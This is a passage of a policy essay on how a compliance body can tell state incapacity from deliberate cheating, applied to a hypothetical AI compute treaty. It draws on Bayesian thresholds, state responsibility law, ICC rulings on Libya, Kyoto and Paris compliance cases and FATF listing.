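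A likelihood ratio also compares only the explanations included in it. Suppose the compliance body had allowed for deliberate laxity, starting with 20% for defection, 20% for laxity and 60% for incapacity. If records disappear in 15% of cases of laxity, the missing records bring defection to 50% instead of 60%, with the other two at 25% each. The overall case against the government is stronger, because defection and laxity together stand at 75%, but the compliance body knows less about what the government did.

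### How sure must a compliance body be?

Suppose the probability of defection is *P*, and the body must choose between help and pressure. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly pressing a state that could not comply, and *M* the cost of wrongly helping one that was cheating. Pressure has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*W* and help has one of *PM*. Pressure is therefore the better choice if

*P* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

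With Bayes' theorem, we can use the same rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be. The last column of the table assumes a starting probability of 20%.

| Cost of wrong pressure (*W*) | Cost of wrong help (*M*) | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.44 |

The missing records have a ratio of 6, which is enough to justify pressure in the second row but not in the first. In the third row, the body should apply pressure before it has found any sign, and stop only if the evidence clearly favours incapacity. Kaplow makes the same point with medicine. A doctor should give a treatment that would save a sick patient's life and do a healthy one little harm, even when illness is unlikely and the test was uninformative. Similarly, a regulator may refuse to license a nuclear power plant because of a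 small chance of disaster.

Governments that fear a secret training run will think the third row describes their situation. That makes the rule alarming, because it allows coercion on thin evidence against a state that is probably innocent, and the larger the feared catastrophe, the less evidence is needed. Because the fear is also hard to check, a rival of State A could name an enormous figure for *M* and justify pressure on almost any country with a data centre.

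Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, objects to thresholds below one half in criminal trials because they require a judge to convict someone who is more likely innocent than guilty. Günther derives the threshold from the same kind of calculation but lets only the severity of an undeserved punishment change it, so a harsher punishment requires more evidence, and the harm of letting a guilty person go never lowers the threshold. In an example with a thirty-year sentence for murder, wrongly convicting is ten times as bad as wrongly acquitting, so the judge must be about 91% sure of guilt.

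Günther reaches this result by assuming that a trial aims only to give people what they deserve and to avoid punishing those who do not deserve it, which leaves out deterrence and protection from future harm. A compliance body could not ignore either, so the argument does not carry over to everything it does. It does seem right for a formal finding that a government cheated, which is close to a conviction. An extra inspection, however, takes up some of an innocent state's time and causes it some embarrassment, so *W* is small, and a 10% suspicion may be enough. Trade sanctions could wreck a small economy or drive the state out of the agreement, which makes *W* large. The body needs a separate threshold for each measure, and the size of the danger alone does not settle whether a harsh measure is justified.

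The body may also be able to wait and look further, which is worthwhile only if the result could change its decision. Given the missing records, the probability of defection is 60%. Another search has a 20% chance of finding an independent sign of the same strength, which would raise the probability to 90%, while finding nothing would lower it to about 53%. If the threshold for applying pressure is 75%, the search might change the decision from help to pressure. If the threshold is 50%, the body would apply pressure either way, and the search would only give State B more time to finish its run.

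### Deterrence needs a different rule

The reasoning so far concerns only how to treat one state from now on. If the aim is to deter future violations, Kaplow finds that the rule should not depend on the starting probability. A government tempted to cheat cares how often cheating leads to punishment, not what share of the states already punished were guilty. The evidence needed then depends on how the benefit of the extra violations a slightly lower threshold would deter compares with the value of the harmless conduct it would discourage. For an AI agreement, that harmless conduct might include joining the agreement or hosting a data centre for foreign customers.

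This explains how Urpelainen's donor can be right to suspend cooperation with a recipient it knows to be honest. The suspension is meant to keep the recipient honest, and the donor learns nothing about guilt from it. A compliance body could do the same by attaching a modest, automatic suspension to every apparent failure, without accusing anyone of cheating. State A would sometimes suffer for things it could not prevent, so the suspension would have to be short and mild enough that staying in the agreement was still worthwhile. But such a suspension would not deter a government that wants a secret model as badly as State B's does, and heavier penalties would require evidence about State B itself.

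## Does international law ask about intent?

A state can be legally responsible for breaking a treaty even if nobody in its government meant to. An automatic suspension with no accusation of cheating would therefore fit existing law fairly well. The standard statement of that law is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles written by a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

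Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when its conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and breaches one of its international obligations. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2007) explains that intent matters only if the obligation requires it. The Genocide Convention does require it, because it defines genocide by the intent to destroy a group. Negligence and damage also matter only if the obligation requires them. If a treaty obliges its members to pass a uniform law, a state breaches the treaty by not passing the law, and the other members do not have to show that this harmed them.

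Failing to act can also be a breach, and the commission notes that claims about omissions are at least as common as claims about actions. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. The ruling depended on Albania's knowledge, not on whether it wanted to sink ships.

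If State A had promised that no prohibited run would take place on its territory, it broke that promise when the anonymous customer passed 10^24 operations. It would then owe full reparation for any injury the breach caused, and the general rule on reparation makes no reduction for honest failure. State A and State B would both be violators in law, and State A would need a recognised defence to escape responsibility.

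### When is compliance impossible?

Force majeure is the defence closest to a plea of incapacity. Article 23, which the online legal collection Trans-Lex reproduces, excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it "materially impossible" to comply. A state cannot use the defence if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

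A lack of staff rarely meets this test. State A's government knew how many officials it had when it joined the agreement, so the shortage was not unforeseen. Compliance was not materially impossible either, since the police could have cut the power to the data centre. That would have been very costly, but the article makes no exception for cost. State A also had three years to pass a know-your-customer law, so its own inaction contributed to the problem. A lack of money usually fails the test for similar reasons, because governments have some control over their budgets and a bad year tends to make compliance harder rather than impossible.

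State A would, however, have a good defence if a foreign army seized its data centre and trained a model there. Ukraine's declaration on the Council of Europe's AI convention means Ukraine will not have to prove later that compliance in its occupied areas was impossible.

### Results and reasonable efforts

Because force majeure is so narrow, the wording of the original duty matters a great deal. A duty of result requires a state to bring about or prevent a particular outcome. A duty of due diligence requires effort, so a state can fulfil it even if the outcome is bad, and a state that makes no effort breaches it even if others did the harm. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible because its authorities had not taken steps that the situation clearly called for.

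The same court addressed what counts as reasonable for a weak state in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) records that the UN General Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow if their acts and omissions cause significant harm. The judges answered unanimously. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), they found that parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* lists regulating private actors among the things states must do, so the duty covers private polluters as well.

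Such a standard compares each state's effort with what it could have done. Suppose State A and a rich country with 300 AI inspectors both miss the same anonymous customer. The rich country might be in breach because its inspectors never visited the data centre. State A could not have sent a team of specialists, but it could have copied another country's law, written to the company that owned the building, and asked for help. If it did those things, it may have met its duty even though the run went ahead.

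The duty is still demanding. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, writes that states must do their utmost under both treaties and customary law (rules that states follow in practice because they consider them binding). A poor state that does very little would fail this test. The effort expected should also rise as a state becomes richer or receives training. The main drawback is that somebody has to judge what each state can do, and the state itself has most of the relevant information.

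The advisory opinion is not binding and concerns greenhouse gases, but it shows that the same legal duty can require different things of different states without exempting the weak ones.

### When does a company act for the state?

A state's duty to police private actors matters only if the actors are private. If the law treats a training run as the government's own act, it does not matter how hard the government tried to prevent it. Normally a company's conduct does not count as the state's, and the International Law Commission says that state ownership alone does not change this. A government-owned cloud provider may still be acting commercially when it rents out chips.

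There are three main exceptions. Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. If a railway company has police powers, an arrest by its officers is an act of the state, but a ticket sale is not. If State A's law let a private firm license data centres, the firm's licensing decisions would count as the state's, but its own cloud business would not. Article 8 covers companies that act under a state's direction or control, such as a contractor that trains a model on the instructions of State B's army. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. State A could become responsible in this way by declaring the customer's model a national project.

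The rules are stricter for the state's own organs. The conduct of an army, a ministry or a junior official acting in an official capacity counts as the state's, even if they exceed their powers. State B would therefore be responsible for a training run that its army carried out, even if the president had forbidden it and could not stop it.

Regional governments are state organs too. When the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay an execution in Arizona, it held that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. A treaty can make an exception for federal states, but without one a national government cannot escape responsibility by citing its constitution. Finland is therefore responsible for its failures to comply with EU law even if the autonomy of the Åland Islands explains them.

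These rules determine who is responsible once investigators have established who rented the chips and on whose orders. They do not require anyone to decide whether a government was unable or unwilling to comply.

### Unwilling or unable

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, distinguishes inability from unwillingness. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but it normally leaves a case to a state that is already investigating or prosecuting it. Under Article 17, the court can still take the case if the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to carry out the proceedings.

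The article defines the two conditions separately. A state is unwilling if at least one of the following is true, judged by international principles of due process:

- It is conducting the proceedings to shield the person from criminal responsibility.
- There has been an unjustified delay that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice.
- The proceedings are not independent or impartial, and the way the state conducts them is inconsistent with such an intent.

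A state is unable if its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed, or is unavailable, and it therefore cannot obtain the accused, cannot obtain the necessary evidence and testimony, or cannot otherwise carry out the proceedings.

The criteria for unwillingness all concern the state's aims, while those for inability do not. Judges can seldom observe a government's aims, so they infer them from its conduct. For example, they decide whether a delay is suspicious by comparing the timetable with the complexity of the case. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014), the appeal judges added that unwillingness generally means something like a sham trial that lets the suspect evade justice. An unfair trial is not enough by itself, although violations of a suspect's rights can be so extreme that the proceedings no longer offer any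 genuine justice.

### One government, two rulings

The court applied these definitions to Libya twice in 2013. In 2011, it had issued arrest warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the dictator's son and heir apparent, and Abdullah Al-Senussi, the head of military intelligence. After the regime fell, the new government asked to try both men in Libya. The same three judges ruled on the two requests less than five months apart and reached opposite conclusions.

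| | Gaddafi (May 2013) | Al-Senussi (October 2013) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who held him | A militia in Zintan | The government, in a Tripoli prison |
| Evidence Libya showed | A few items | Many witness statements, written orders, medical and flight records |
| Witness protection | No programme shown | No programme shown |
| Defence lawyer | None, after repeated attempts | None, but local lawyers had offered |
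| Progress | None towards a transfer to Tripoli | Case had reached the accusation stage |
| Finding | Libya unable | Libya neither unwilling nor unable |

In Gaddafi's case, the International Criminal Court (2013) had no doubt that the government was doing everything it could to move him to Tripoli. But the militia had held him for eighteen months, and Libyan law did not allow a trial in his absence while the authorities knew where in the country he was. Prosecutors could not interview two witnesses because the government did not control the prisons that held them. The judges accepted that Libyan courts might be functioning in general, but found the system unavailable for this case. Having found Libya unable, they did not decide whether it was also unwilling.

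Libya's courts were no better protected when the International Criminal Court issued its *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2013), but the judges could point to work that the authorities had already done. Libya said that it had recorded evidence from more than 200 witnesses in the case against him and 37 other former officials. A hearing had also taken place in Tripoli without incident in September 2013. Al-Senussi still had no defence lawyer, which could have stopped the trial, but the judges saw no reason to doubt Libya's statement that several lawyers were willing to take the case.

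The judges treated the lack of witness protection as possible evidence of inability, because frightened witnesses might not testify. It would have suggested unwillingness only if Libya had deliberately left witnesses in danger, and the judges found no sign of that. They also attributed Al-Senussi's lack of a lawyer mainly to the security situation rather than to any plan to avoid justice.

Libya had the burden of proof in both cases because it was challenging the court's right to hear them. It had to support its claims with specific evidence, but its willingness or ability had to be debated only if there was reason to doubt that the proceedings were genuine. Anyone who alleged such a reason had to support it too. The judges acknowledged that this put Al-Senussi's defence lawyers at a disadvantage, since they had not been able to visit him despite a court order, but ruled anyway.

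The appeals weaken the Gaddafi case as a precedent on inability. Libya had also failed to prove that it was investigating the same conduct as the court, and the appeal judges upheld that finding, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Gaddafi ICC trial to go ahead, say appeals judges*. One judge dissented, whereas the appeal judges in Al-Senussi's case were unanimous.

Neither ruling led to a trial in The Hague. No one had claimed responsibility for Gaddafi's killing in February 2026 when Chatham House published *The killing of Saif al-Islam Gaddafi* (2026). Libya Security Monitor reported in *ICC Deputy Prosecutor briefs UNSC on Libya developments* (2026) that in May the court still could not close his case because it had no death certificate.

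An AI agreement could borrow the separate definitions of inability and unwillingness, but the incentives would be different. Libya wanted to appear capable because it would lose the right to try its own citizens if it was found unable. If inability brought money and extra time, governments would have a reason to appear weak, so it would make sense to put the burden of proof on the state that claims inability. The criminal court could also leave the question of willingness open in Gaddafi's case because either finding would have had the same result, whereas a compliance body would often have to answer it to choose between help and pressure.

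### Writing the duty for data centres

Suppose an AI agreement obliged each party to ensure that no training run above 10^24 operations took place on its territory. The compliance body would only have to prove that such a run had happened and where. State B would be in breach even if it blamed a rogue contractor. But State A would also be in breach, no matter how hard it had tried to prevent the run, so weak states might decide not to join.

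Suppose the agreement only required reasonable efforts, within each state's capabilities, to prevent prohibited runs by private actors. State A would not be in breach merely because four officials failed to detect what the chips were doing. It would probably be in breach for going three years without a know-your-customer law, unless it had tried to pass one and asked for help. This wording would help State B much more. If its army trained the model, the duty would not clearly apply, since it concerns private actors. If State B blamed a contractor, the compliance body would have to investigate what the regulator knew and could have done, and State B would control most of the evidence.

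Drafters can avoid much of this trouble by writing several duties instead of one. The table assumes that State B has a know-your-customer law and that State A has declared its only data centre.

| Duty | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not carry out or order a prohibited run | Kept | Broken |
| Declare every large data centre | Kept | Broken |
| Pass a know-your-customer law within two years | Broken | Kept |
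| Make reasonable efforts to prevent private runs | Depends on what it tried | Relevant only if the run was private |

The first three duties are strict, so the compliance body can establish a breach without examining anyone's motives. The duties a state has broken also give some evidence of the cause. Weak states often lack the required laws, whereas a government that orders a prohibited run has plainly made a choice. A hidden facility is more ambiguous, because a weak government may not know it exists.

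The agreement could also define a more serious violation that requires intent, as the Genocide Convention does for genocide, and reserve the heaviest penalties for that violation. But if every breach required proof of intent, State B could admit that the run took place and still deny that it had broken the agreement.

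## Did the Kyoto Protocol sort violations by cause?

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, sorted violations by the duty broken rather than by cause. Its Compliance Committee had a facilitative branch to help states and an enforcement branch to penalise them. Each case went to the branch responsible for the duty that the state appeared to have broken. The committee therefore never had to decide why a state had failed, although the branches' names suggest that one dealt with inability and the other with cheating. Other agreements with several separate duties can also send each kind of breach to a different body.

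Article 18 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC, 2023) required the parties to consider the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of non-compliance when they listed the consequences. The procedure that negotiators agreed on in Marrakesh in 2001 repeats the phrase for reporting failures but prescribes the same response to all of them.

### Which branch heard which case

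UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) gives each branch ten members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The facilitative branch can offer advice, help a state find money and technology, and make recommendations. The enforcement branch, whose members need legal experience, decides whether an industrialised country has exceeded its emissions limit, has broken the rules on measuring and reporting emissions, or no longer qualifies for Kyoto's trading schemes. Those schemes let states buy and sell emission allowances and earn credits from projects abroad.

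Which branch handled a case also depended on the date. During the first period of emissions limits, from 2008 to 2012, the facilitative branch handled states that seemed likely to exceed their limits. The enforcement branch took over once the period had ended and the emissions could be counted. For reporting systems, the facilitative branch could give early advice only until the start of 2008. A country with too few statisticians could therefore have received advice in 2007 but lost its trading rights over the same shortage in 2009.

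Most cases began when an expert review team, made up of specialists who checked a country's emissions figures, found a serious problem and raised a "question of implementation". A state could also report itself or another state. The chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches then assigned the case to one of them, and the enforcement branch could pass a case to the facilitative branch "where appropriate".

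The consequences also depended on which duty the state had broken. For a reporting failure, the enforcement branch declared the state non-compliant and demanded a plan. The state explained the cause only after this verdict, in an analysis that the plan had to include. If the failure also made the state ineligible for trading, it lost its trading rights until it had fixed the problem. A state that exceeded its emissions limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

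If either branch could not reach consensus, it needed a three-quarters majority, so three members could block a decision when all ten voted. The enforcement branch also needed separate majorities among its members from industrialised and from developing countries. The suspension of trading rights worried governments enough that, according to Climate Action Network (2021), a loose coalition of industrialised countries outside the EU fought very hard in Marrakesh for a procedure to regain them.

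### How Lithuania lost its trading rights

Experts reviewed Lithuania's 2010 emissions report in September 2010, but the committee did not receive their findings until September 2011. The experts found that Lithuania lacked the capacity to collect enough data and did not prepare its reports on time. It also could not identify all the land whose forests and other uses it had to account for, so it might count some of it twice. UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2011) adds that three earlier review reports had called for substantial improvements.

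At a hearing in Bonn in November 2011, Lithuania admitted that its system had not worked properly in 2010. It had begun an overhaul early that year, new legal arrangements had been operating since July 2011, and more staff were due by December. It asked the enforcement branch to drop the case, postpone the decision or refer the matter to the facilitative branch.

The branch refused all three requests. It held that referral was not appropriate while problems "pertaining to language of a mandatory nature" were unresolved. This meant the case had to stay with the branch because the rule was binding, whatever had caused the breach. The branch also refused to treat delays in the review process as a mitigating factor, although the experts' report had taken almost a year to arrive. It praised Lithuania's "willingness and commitment" to solve the problem, which comes close to a finding of good faith,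 but this did not affect the outcome. On 21 December 2011 the branch declared Lithuania non-compliant, suspended its trading rights and gave it six months to submit a plan.

Lithuania sent the plan after three months. The branch approved it in May 2012, and in June Lithuania asked for its rights back. Its new argument was that the experts who had reviewed its 2011 report had raised no question of implementation. Those experts had still found gaps in its archives and land data. UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of Section X concerning the request for reinstatement* (2012) commends the progress but refuses the request, because the three experts who advised the branch thought that only another visit to the country could establish whether the new measures worked. The Lithuanian news site 15min (2012) reported that the environment ministry maintained it had already improved the system.

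A review team visited on 28 and 29 September, found the archive fully in order, and concluded that Lithuania now had the institutions and data to identify its land. UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of Section X concerning reinstatement* (2012) notes that a few measures in the plan were unfinished, but the branch restored Lithuania's trading rights on 24 October 2012.

Lithuania was well within its emissions limit throughout. Its emissions in 2010 were 57% below their 1990 level, according to the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *The Scheme for Allocation, Use and Trading of Greenhouse Gas Emission Allowances* (2012). That left it with allowances to sell, so the suspension was expensive. The environment ministry had planned to earn about 748 million litas (€217 million) for its climate programme in 2010–2012, but the programme received only about 252 million between the start of 2011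 and July 2012. The suspension probably explains only part of this shortfall, since the plan also covered two years before the suspension began. Lithuanian companies also lost out because they could not trade allowances with foreign buyers for months.

The auditors blamed the ministry for failing to correct recurring errors in time and advised it to strengthen its institutions. Their account suggests both incapacity and some neglect of earlier warnings, so a compliance body would have found it hard to classify the case as one or the other. The enforcement branch did not have to, because it only had to decide whether the system worked.

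### Other reporting failures

The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases against eleven states, with Ukraine appearing twice. At least five concerned national systems for measuring and reporting emissions. The table shows those five and a dispute over Croatia's allowance.

| State | Problem | Final decision | Trading rights restored | Time suspended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | Reporting work changed hands twice | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 months |
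| Croatia | Disputed the size of its allowance | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 months |
| Romania | Reporting system not fully working | August 2011 | July 2012 | 10½ months |
| Ukraine | Reporting system not fully working | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | Too little capacity, poor land data | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months |
| Slovakia | Reporting system partly impaired | August 2012 | Never lost | None |

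Greece's trouble began when its environment ministry took over the technical work from a contractor, then gave part of it to another. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) describes reviewers who could not tell who was responsible for what or whether the old team had passed on its knowledge, and who had not been able to meet the new staff. An inventory due in April 2007 arrived in November. The enforcement branch sent Greece's first plan back for revision, then restored its rights on 13 November 2008, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*.

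Slovakia was treated more leniently because its failure was smaller. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012), some functions of Slovakia's system had worked badly during one review, so the branch declared it non-compliant but let it continue trading. The branch therefore took into account how serious a failure was, but not what had caused it.

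Croatia, by contrast, had the officials to calculate its allowance, but it and the experts arrived at different figures. It accepted the experts' figures in December 2011 and regained its trading rights six weeks later. It could presumably have accepted them two years earlier. Chayes and Chayes might call this a good-faith dispute over what the rules meant, while a stricter observer would call it a refusal to comply. The breach lasted more than twice as long as any of the capacity failures, which is some evidence that a breach's length can help reveal its cause, though one such case cannot show how reliable that sign is.

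Romania and Ukraine had broken the same rules on national systems as Lithuania. Romania needed three progress reports before it got its rights back. Ukraine was back before the enforcement branch in 2016, where it asked for a referral to the facilitative branch and got the same answer as Lithuania.

### What did the facilitative branch do?

The facilitative branch, which existed to help states, had very little to do. According to UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017), no state reported itself in the branch's first eleven years, and the enforcement branch referred no cases to it. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, states have reported their own difficulties.

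The facilitative branch received one formal complaint. In May 2006 South Africa, acting for a large group of developing countries, complained that 15 parties were late with their national communications, which are periodic reports on climate policy. The 15 included Germany, France, Canada and Russia, but also much smaller states such as Liechtenstein and Luxembourg. The branch dropped the cases against Latvia and Slovenia because they submitted their reports before it considered the matter. For the other 13, it could not get the three-quarters majority needed to decide either to proceed or not to proceed, and the rules did not provide for that outcome. The branch missed a chance to ask why the reports were late, which mattered because a shortage of officials is a more plausible excuse for Liechtenstein than for Germany.

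Luxembourg still had not sent its report in October 2008, nearly three years after the deadline. The committee asked the parties in 2007 and 2009 what it should do about such delays. The parties urged the late states to hurry but did not answer the question, so in 2010 the branch began writing letters. It asked Monaco, which was late with its next report, whether it would like help. Monaco promised the report for early November, missed that date, and delivered it in March 2011 after a second letter. In 2014 Monaco was late again and replied that it needed no support. Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein later came before the enforcement branch.

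The facilitative branch also looked for states likely to exceed their emissions limits. It considered Italy, Austria and Croatia from 2012, decided each time that it had too little information to issue an early warning, and concluded in 2014 that all three were on track. It exchanged letters with only two states in eleven years, and there is no sign that either accepted its help. Governments may have seen little point in asking for advice from a committee whose other branch could take away their trading rights. The facilitative branch also had no budget for aid and could only help a state look for money elsewhere.

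### Canada's exit

The second state, Canada, had promised to keep its emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their base-year level, but it projected that they would be 21% above. The projected gap was 27% of base-year emissions in each of the five years. With the multiplier of 1.3, the penalty would have cut Canada's next allowance by about 35% of base-year emissions for each of those years.

Canada could have closed the gap by buying allowances from states like Lithuania, but it told the reviewers that it did not plan to use the trading schemes much. Canada's provinces have their own powers over climate policy, and a federal government might blame them for missing a target. That excuse would fail Tallberg's test, because Ottawa could have bought allowances without the provinces.

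In late 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave the treaty on 15 December 2012. It remained a party until then, so the facilitative branch decided to issue its first early warning. The branch's chair, Khalid Abuleif, wrote to Canada on 9 February 2012, offering a dialogue and asking whether Canada wanted advice. Canada's chief negotiator answered in April that the country would no longer be a party by the time anyone assessed its compliance, and that there was "little value in further engagement". In October the branch published the letters and closed the case.

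Canada chose not to do what it had promised, but this is not a proven case of deliberate defection, because withdrawing from the protocol was lawful and no one formally found that Canada had exceeded its limit. The enforcement branch could not act on the limit until the commitment period was over, and the penalty would have come out of an allowance that Canada gave up by leaving. A larger penalty of the same kind would have increased the benefit of withdrawing. The branch had dropped an earlier case against Canada, over its registry of emission allowances, in June 2008, a day after the hearing.

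### Did suspension work?

The best defence of the Kyoto system is that states that lost their trading rights usually fixed their reporting within a year. Three review reports had recommended improvements to Lithuania before its suspension, and much of that work was still not done in 2011. States did not lose trading rights for submitting national communications late, and Luxembourg neglected its report for years.

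The suspensions may not be the only reason these states improved. Lithuania began its overhaul in early 2010, before the committee had a case against it, although it could already see what had happened to Greece. Nobody can compare these states with similar ones that received only advice, because the enforcement branch never referred a case. The threat of suspension was also strongest against states with allowances to sell. It would have affected Canada much less, since Canada did not intend to trade much.

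The defence also depends on violators being able to pay to fix their problems. The enforcement branch dealt only with industrialised countries, including the former communist states of Europe, and Lithuania paid for extra staff itself. A poorer country might have lost the income from emissions trading and still been unable to pay for the fixes.

Suspending a state from emissions trading could still be justified without blaming it. If a state cannot count its emissions, buyers cannot know whether the allowances it sells are spare. UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism* lists supporting the carbon market's credibility as one purpose of the system. For the same reason, an AI agreement could stop State A from renting chips to foreign customers until inspectors had confirmed that its know-your-customer checks worked. The agreement would probably also have to pay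 for some of the checks.

This would do little about State B. Fifteen months passed between the experts' review of Lithuania's report and the final decision, while State B's secret training run takes two months. State B could also withdraw, as Canada did, and it would keep the finished model, which, unlike Canada's excess emissions, would be an asset.

### The Paris Agreement's committee

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state set its own climate target, and it has no enforcement branch. Article 15 requires its compliance committee to be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case on its own if a state has not submitted a climate pledge or a mandatory report. If the information in a state's reports is significantly and persistently inconsistent with the rules, the committee needs the state's consent to take up the case. It can hold a dialogue with the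 state, help it find finance, recommend an action plan or publish findings of fact, but it does not judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough or whether the state has fulfilled it.

A state before the Paris Agreement's compliance committee can explain its lack of capacity, and the committee can take that into account when it chooses a measure. The Paris rules therefore pay more attention to cause than Kyoto's enforcement branch did. They can do so because no penalty depends on the cause, which also means a government gains little by feigning incapacity, except perhaps some aid. However, the committee has no penalty to use against a government that could comply but prefers not to. It also cannot keep a state from leaving the agreement, as the United States did in January 2026 after giving a year's notice.

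## How does the anti-money-laundering system move from help to pressure?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, offers a state help before applying pressure. A country with weak controls first gets time to repair them. If it doesn't, its government must commit publicly to a plan with deadlines. If it then neglects the plan, the FATF asks other countries' banks to treat business with it as suspicious. The FATF looks at whether ministers have committed to the plan and whether the country is making progress, but doesn't formally decide whether the government was unable or unwilling to comply.

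A state's task in fighting money laundering is close to State A's. Private criminals do most of the laundering, through banks, lawyers and estate agents that the state is supposed to supervise. Know-your-customer checks are one of the main defences.

### Laws and results

Experts from other countries evaluate each state, on a six-year cycle in the current round (FATF, 2022). They give separate grades for technical compliance, which measures the country's laws and institutions against 40 Recommendations, and for effectiveness, which covers 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute launderers. If State A copied another country's know-your-customer law, its technical compliance grades would rise at once, but its effectiveness grades would not rise until somebody applied the law.

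Under the FATF's procedures of October 2024, a country qualifies for closer review if its marks meet any one of these tests:

- It has one of the two lowest grades on at least 15 Recommendations.
- It has one of those grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and making money laundering a crime.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine outcomes, and low on at least two.
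- Its effectiveness is low on at least six outcomes.

These tests measure how badly the system works, whatever the reason. A country with excellent laws can still fail on results alone.

### From observation to countermeasures

The country then has an observation period, usually 12 months, to make the most important repairs with advice from the FATF or a regional partner body. If it finishes or nearly finishes them, it leaves the process without appearing on either of the FATF's lists. Otherwise, experts from other states consult the country and draw up a revised plan with a deadline for each item. The FATF also asks the country's government for a high-level political commitment.

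A state that commits goes on the grey list, officially "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring". The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers. A state that refuses to commit, or makes too little progress, goes on the black list. The FATF then asks its members to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and transactions. If the failure continues, the FATF can call for countermeasures, such as refusing to let the country's banks open branches abroad.

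From about a year after the commitment, the FATF may find progress insufficient if the country has missed the deadlines for most items, even if the government tried to meet them. It may also do so if the country stops cooperating or otherwise shows that its commitment has lapsed. This second ground is closer to a judgement about motive, but the FATF bases it on the government's conduct and does not have to establish what ministers intended.

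To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and then host a visit by at least five people who have followed its case. The visit normally lasts two days, and the visitors check that the reforms are working and that a senior minister still supports them.

### South Africa and Pakistan

The FATF put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023. Its evaluators had noted that years of high-level corruption had undermined the agencies that fight financial crime, so the country's incapacity resulted partly from choices made by earlier leaders. South Africa's plan required evidence of results, including more investigations of complex money laundering. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, 2025) records that the FATF removed South Africa in October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, after progress on their main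 deficiencies. South Africa had committed to its plan and completed it in under three years, so the FATF did not need to apportion blame.

Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. By June 2021 it had completed 26 of the 27 items in its first plan. The remaining item required it to show that it was investigating and prosecuting senior leaders of terrorist groups on the UN's sanctions lists. Training bank supervisors could not meet that requirement. Some suspects were also easy to find. Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, had lived openly in Lahore for years. A Pakistani court convicted him of terrorist financing in February 2020, days before a FATF meeting due to review Pakistan's progress. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that pressure helped. The case also shows why a compliance body should look at which items remain, because Pakistan's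 last one depended much more on political will than on staff.

### Myanmar, Iran and North Korea

Myanmar committed to a plan in February 2020, with deadlines that expired in September 2021. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) explains that FATF moved Myanmar to the black list in October 2022 because most of the plan was still undone a year after the deadlines. The army had seized power in February 2021 and soon lost control of much of the country. Myanmar's failure could therefore have come from incapacity, indifference or both, but the missed deadlines were enough for FATF to act.

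The FATF has been slower to go further. In October 2024 it threatened to consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by February 2025, according to *FATF Public Statements* (2024) from the FIAU, Malta's financial intelligence unit. A notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) gives the deadline as June 2026, and the FATF postponed it to October in a statement that June. At the end of October Myanmar still faced only enhanced checks, according to a US Treasury notice reproduced in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The delay is partly due to the wording of the threat, because any step forward counts as further progress. In June, for example, the FATF credited Myanmar with investigating more cross-border cases and seizing more criminal assets. This is a reasonable way to treat a weak state, but it would also let an unwilling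 state set its own pace.

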